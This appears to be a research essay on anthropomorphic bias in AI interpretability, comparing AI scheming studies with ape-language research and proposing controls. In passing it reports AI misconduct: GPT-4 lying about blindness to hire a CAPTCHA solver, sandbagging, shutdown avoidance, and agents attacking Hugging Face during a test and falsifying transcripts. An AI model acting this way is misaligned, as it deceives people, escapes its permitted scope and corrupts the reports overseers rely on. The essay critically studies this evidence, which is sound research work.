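One of their examples shows how interpreters could become biased towards attributing mental states to a model. Developers train a model on text that gives it human-like traits. Other researchers then look for signs of discomfort or hesitation in its output to test whether it is only pretending to accept its training. If the training on that text produced those signs, they are poor evidence of any underlying state, but an interpreter who reads them as she would a person's will conclude that the model is pretending.

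### Anthropomorphism as an unconscious heuristic

In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers spontaneously described the shapes as characters with intentions. Dacey (2017), in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, argues that people anthropomorphise animals in a similar way. He describes this "intuitive anthropomorphism" as a heuristic of our unconscious folk psychology, the everyday understanding of minds that lets us predict what other people will do. He thinks researchers should therefore treat it like other cognitive biases and look at experiments to find out when it misleads them.

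On this basis Dacey rejects Morgan's canon, which most respondents in the 2021 survey of animal researchers still called important. He thinks the evidence about the heuristic counts against the canon, and that the usual account of the heuristic oversimplifies it. Both points are plausible. The canon is a rule for choosing among explanations a researcher already has, and an unconscious heuristic may by then have determined which behaviour she noticed, how she described it and which explanations she thought of.

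The canon also corrects only for seeing too much mind, but the heuristic may sometimes lead people to see too little. Dacey cites work by Morewedge, Preston and Wegner on a "timescale bias", in which people see more mind in things that move at roughly human speed. Someone with this bias will see too little mind in a very slow animal, and the canon would make that error worse.

Dacey also cites research on safety checklists in surgery. A checklist requires the surgeon to do a particular thing at a particular time, whether or not she feels the need. This seems a more promising way to control an unconscious habit than a general instruction to be careful. The habit seems more likely to affect interpreters when they read a model's fluent account of its reasons than when they read tables of activations, which don't move or look at anyone.

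### Ape language and AI scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that a field of AI research attributes too much to the systems it studies. It compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which observers took for an invented compound. But nobody had estimated how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded all of Nim Chimpsky's exchanges with his trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, which an animal could produce by signing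 almost at random until the fruit arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Since the prompts aren't public, nobody else can check what other hints it had.

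Critics also say that studies lack controls that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and presented its compliance as evidence that models can strategically underperform on tests, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In other studies, a model that has to both finish a task and shut itself down sometimes avoids the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver just as often without seeming threatening.

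Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic language that the findings don't support. One paper claimed that models often know when someone is evaluating them, because models shown transcripts of conversations could identify which came from evaluations better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This was a fair objection to that experiment, but Gurnee and colleagues' later work on Claude partly answers it. Removing the words "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations changed how it behaved in a scenario it was in itself.

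Researchers who study scheming can fairly reply that one clear deception, without a control group, is enough to refute the claim that a model never deceives its users. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. She may have cheated or made a mistake, and to tell which, we need to know whether she does it repeatedly. Both sides seem right. A single case can show that a model does something harmful, but calling it scheming is a claim about why the model did it, and that claim needs controls.

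They also concede that waiting for a perfect experiment has a drawback, because models improve every few months while apes' abilities stay the same. They accept some early, rough reports but think the field has favoured speed too much. They are less willing to accept that the standard of evidence should be lower because scheming could be catastrophic. As with the vet and the painkiller, high stakes can justify acting on a low probability without making it any higher.

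None of this quite establishes that interpreters wrongly attribute mental states more often than they miss them. Summerfield and colleagues selected studies that reported scheming, so they couldn't have found cases where researchers missed it. The warning we take from history also depends on which example we choose. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how animal research moved away from an overcautious denial of complex minds. History includes both over-attribution, in ape language research, and under-attribution, in behaviourism, but these examples don't show which is more common now.

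Critics who attribute the conclusions to bias point out that a small, close-knit group with strong concerns about AI writes most of the papers. This is a plausible source of motivated reasoning. A study could test whether it affected the conclusions by giving the same transcripts to researchers with and without those concerns and comparing their readings.

#### What a claim about motive needs

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into this attack, so the complaint about contrived scenarios is weaker here. But a claim about motive needs evidence beyond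 the agents' own words. The investigators relied on messages and written reasoning, left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Better evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Stealing the codes would therefore have gained them little, which fits the investigators' reading. A simulated rerun could test that reading directly by giving some agents the codes and others a full description of the scorer. If the investigators are right, the description should prevent the attack more often than the codes do.

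### Controls for both errors

Summerfield and colleagues' recommendations mostly guard against attributing too much to neural networks. Voudouris and colleagues propose controls for attributing either too much or too little. They recommend that researchers systematically vary a task's format, input and structure until they know where a failure comes from, so that they don't wrongly deny that a network has an ability. When a network succeeds, researchers should list other explanations for the success and design tests that separate them. Voudouris and colleagues warn that the right explanation may be hard to think of because it would never apply to a person, so other researchers should check these lists too.

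Their own example of a false attribution shows how hard this is. They cite Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial images as evidence that image-recognition networks rely on superficial features, although that work found that the features help classify ordinary photographs. They seem to call the features superficial partly because people don't use them.

Together with the remedies that others have proposed, these controls give an interpreter five questions to answer before she accepts a claim about a network:

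1. Which simpler mechanisms would produce the same result?
2. Would typical people meet the criterion?
3. Could something outside the ability explain a failure?
4. Does the network use what the interpreter found in it?
5. What does the claim predict about cases nobody has tried?

### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature, the model wrote a line about a garden that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

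Anthropic says the researchers had expected to show that the model doesn't plan, so it is less likely that they saw a plan because they were hoping for one. "Plan" may still be the wrong word for what they found.

There are at least two simpler mechanisms. The model might write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Or the sound of "grab it" might bring rhyming words to the fore, much as hearing "salt" makes a person think of "pepper". A word that is already active would then be more likely to appear and would attract related words, without anything arranging the line to end with it. The three accounts lead to different predictions:

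| Account | Rhyme active at the line break? | Where would an added word appear? | Would earlier grammar fit the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late choice | No | Adding it early has little effect | Only by chance |
| Association | Yes | Anywhere in the line | Only by chance |
| Planning | Yes | At the end | Yes |

The reported results are evidence against the model choosing the last word only when it reaches the end of the line. The added word "green" came at the end of its line, which favours planning over association, but researchers would need to count where added words appear in many poems. Association would be less able to explain a change in grammar. "Bee" and "bees" have nearly the same associations, but "there was" can lead to "a bee" and not to "two bees". If adding "bees" at the line break makes the model write "there were" several words before the end, the model is preparing the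 line for its ending.

Hume's dictum requires that typical people should be able to meet the criterion for planning. Someone writing a verse for a birthday card may think of a rhyme and write towards it without drafting and comparing several complete lines. If planning required comparing drafts, many people who write rhymes wouldn't be planning either. Researchers could run a similar experiment on people by showing them the word "habit" just as they begin the second line. If their lines change as easily as Claude's, we can't count that against Claude without also counting it against people.

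Suppose the model fails to plan when the rhyme is unusual. It processes tokens rather than sounds, so it may not have learned that the two words rhyme. An interpreter could remove this difficulty by giving it the word to end on. Success would then show that the model can steer towards an ending, but not that it can choose one, because the interpreter chose it. Interpretability tools can also miss things, so failing to find a representation of the rhyme at the line break would be weak evidence that there isn't one.

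The interventions are the strongest evidence because they show that the model uses the rhyme. But adding a feature artificially could push the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary writing. To avoid this, researchers could copy the line-break activations from another couplet for which the model would normally produce a different rhyme. They could also make the same change halfway through the first line. If activity at the line break determines the rhyme, the earlier change should have less effect.

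Finally, a claim that Claude plans should yield predictions about tasks other than couplets. For example, the model might also represent the ending early when it writes a joke with a punchline, or a sentence that has to finish with a particular word. Interpreters should write down how often they expect this before they look. If it happens only with rhymes, "picks its rhyme early" would be more accurate than "plans". For now, the evidence supports saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme early and steered the line towards it, which is planning in the same modest sense that the writer of the birthday card plans.

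### A study that could measure the bias

To measure interpreters' bias, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They can make small ones by translating a program directly into weights. For example, they could build 20 networks that add by carrying digits and 20 that add by rotation, all with the same outputs, and ask interpreters to identify each network's method. Researchers should tell the interpreters that half the networks use each method. Otherwise, someone who often answers "carrying" might just be making a reasonable guess that carrying is more common.

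The researchers would randomly assign interpreters to two groups. One group would see ordinary labels, such as "36 + 59" and "tens column". The other would see the same networks and activations, but with arbitrary symbols replacing every digit and name. People who don't know the right answers would then score the interpretations.

Let *H* be the proportion of carrying networks that interpreters describe as carrying, and *F* the proportion of rotation networks that they wrongly describe that way. Psychologists who study perception use two numbers to separate accuracy from lean:

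*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. A higher *d*′ means that interpreters are better at telling the networks apart. A negative *c* means that they lean towards the human-style answer, and a positive *c* that they lean away from it. Some invented results show how the two can come apart:

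| Labels | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Hidden | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |

With these results, interpreters given the ordinary labels would be almost as accurate as the other group but more inclined to see carrying. The labels would be the likely cause, because they were assigned at random. The study would need about 80 judgements of rotation networks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.40 versus 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each person judged several networks, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

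In some cases, the researchers should supply evidence that fits both methods equally well and let interpreters answer "can't tell". An interpreter who confidently answers "carrying" in these cases has made the anthropomorphic error, and one who confidently rules carrying out has made the opposite error. The researchers would also have to check that the remaining cases each have a single right answer, since Méloux and colleagues could fit many algorithms to one tiny network. They could do this by including interventions for which carrying and rotation would produce different outputs.

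Networks built from programs are much tidier than trained ones, so a bias measured on them might be larger or smaller when people interpret a language model. The design could also test the controls directly. A third group could work through the five questions before answering, and a fourth could follow Morgan's canon, treating rotation or carrying as the lower process. A control that helps interpreters judge networks better should raise *d*′. If it changes only *c*, it has just made them more or less willing to see a human mechanism.
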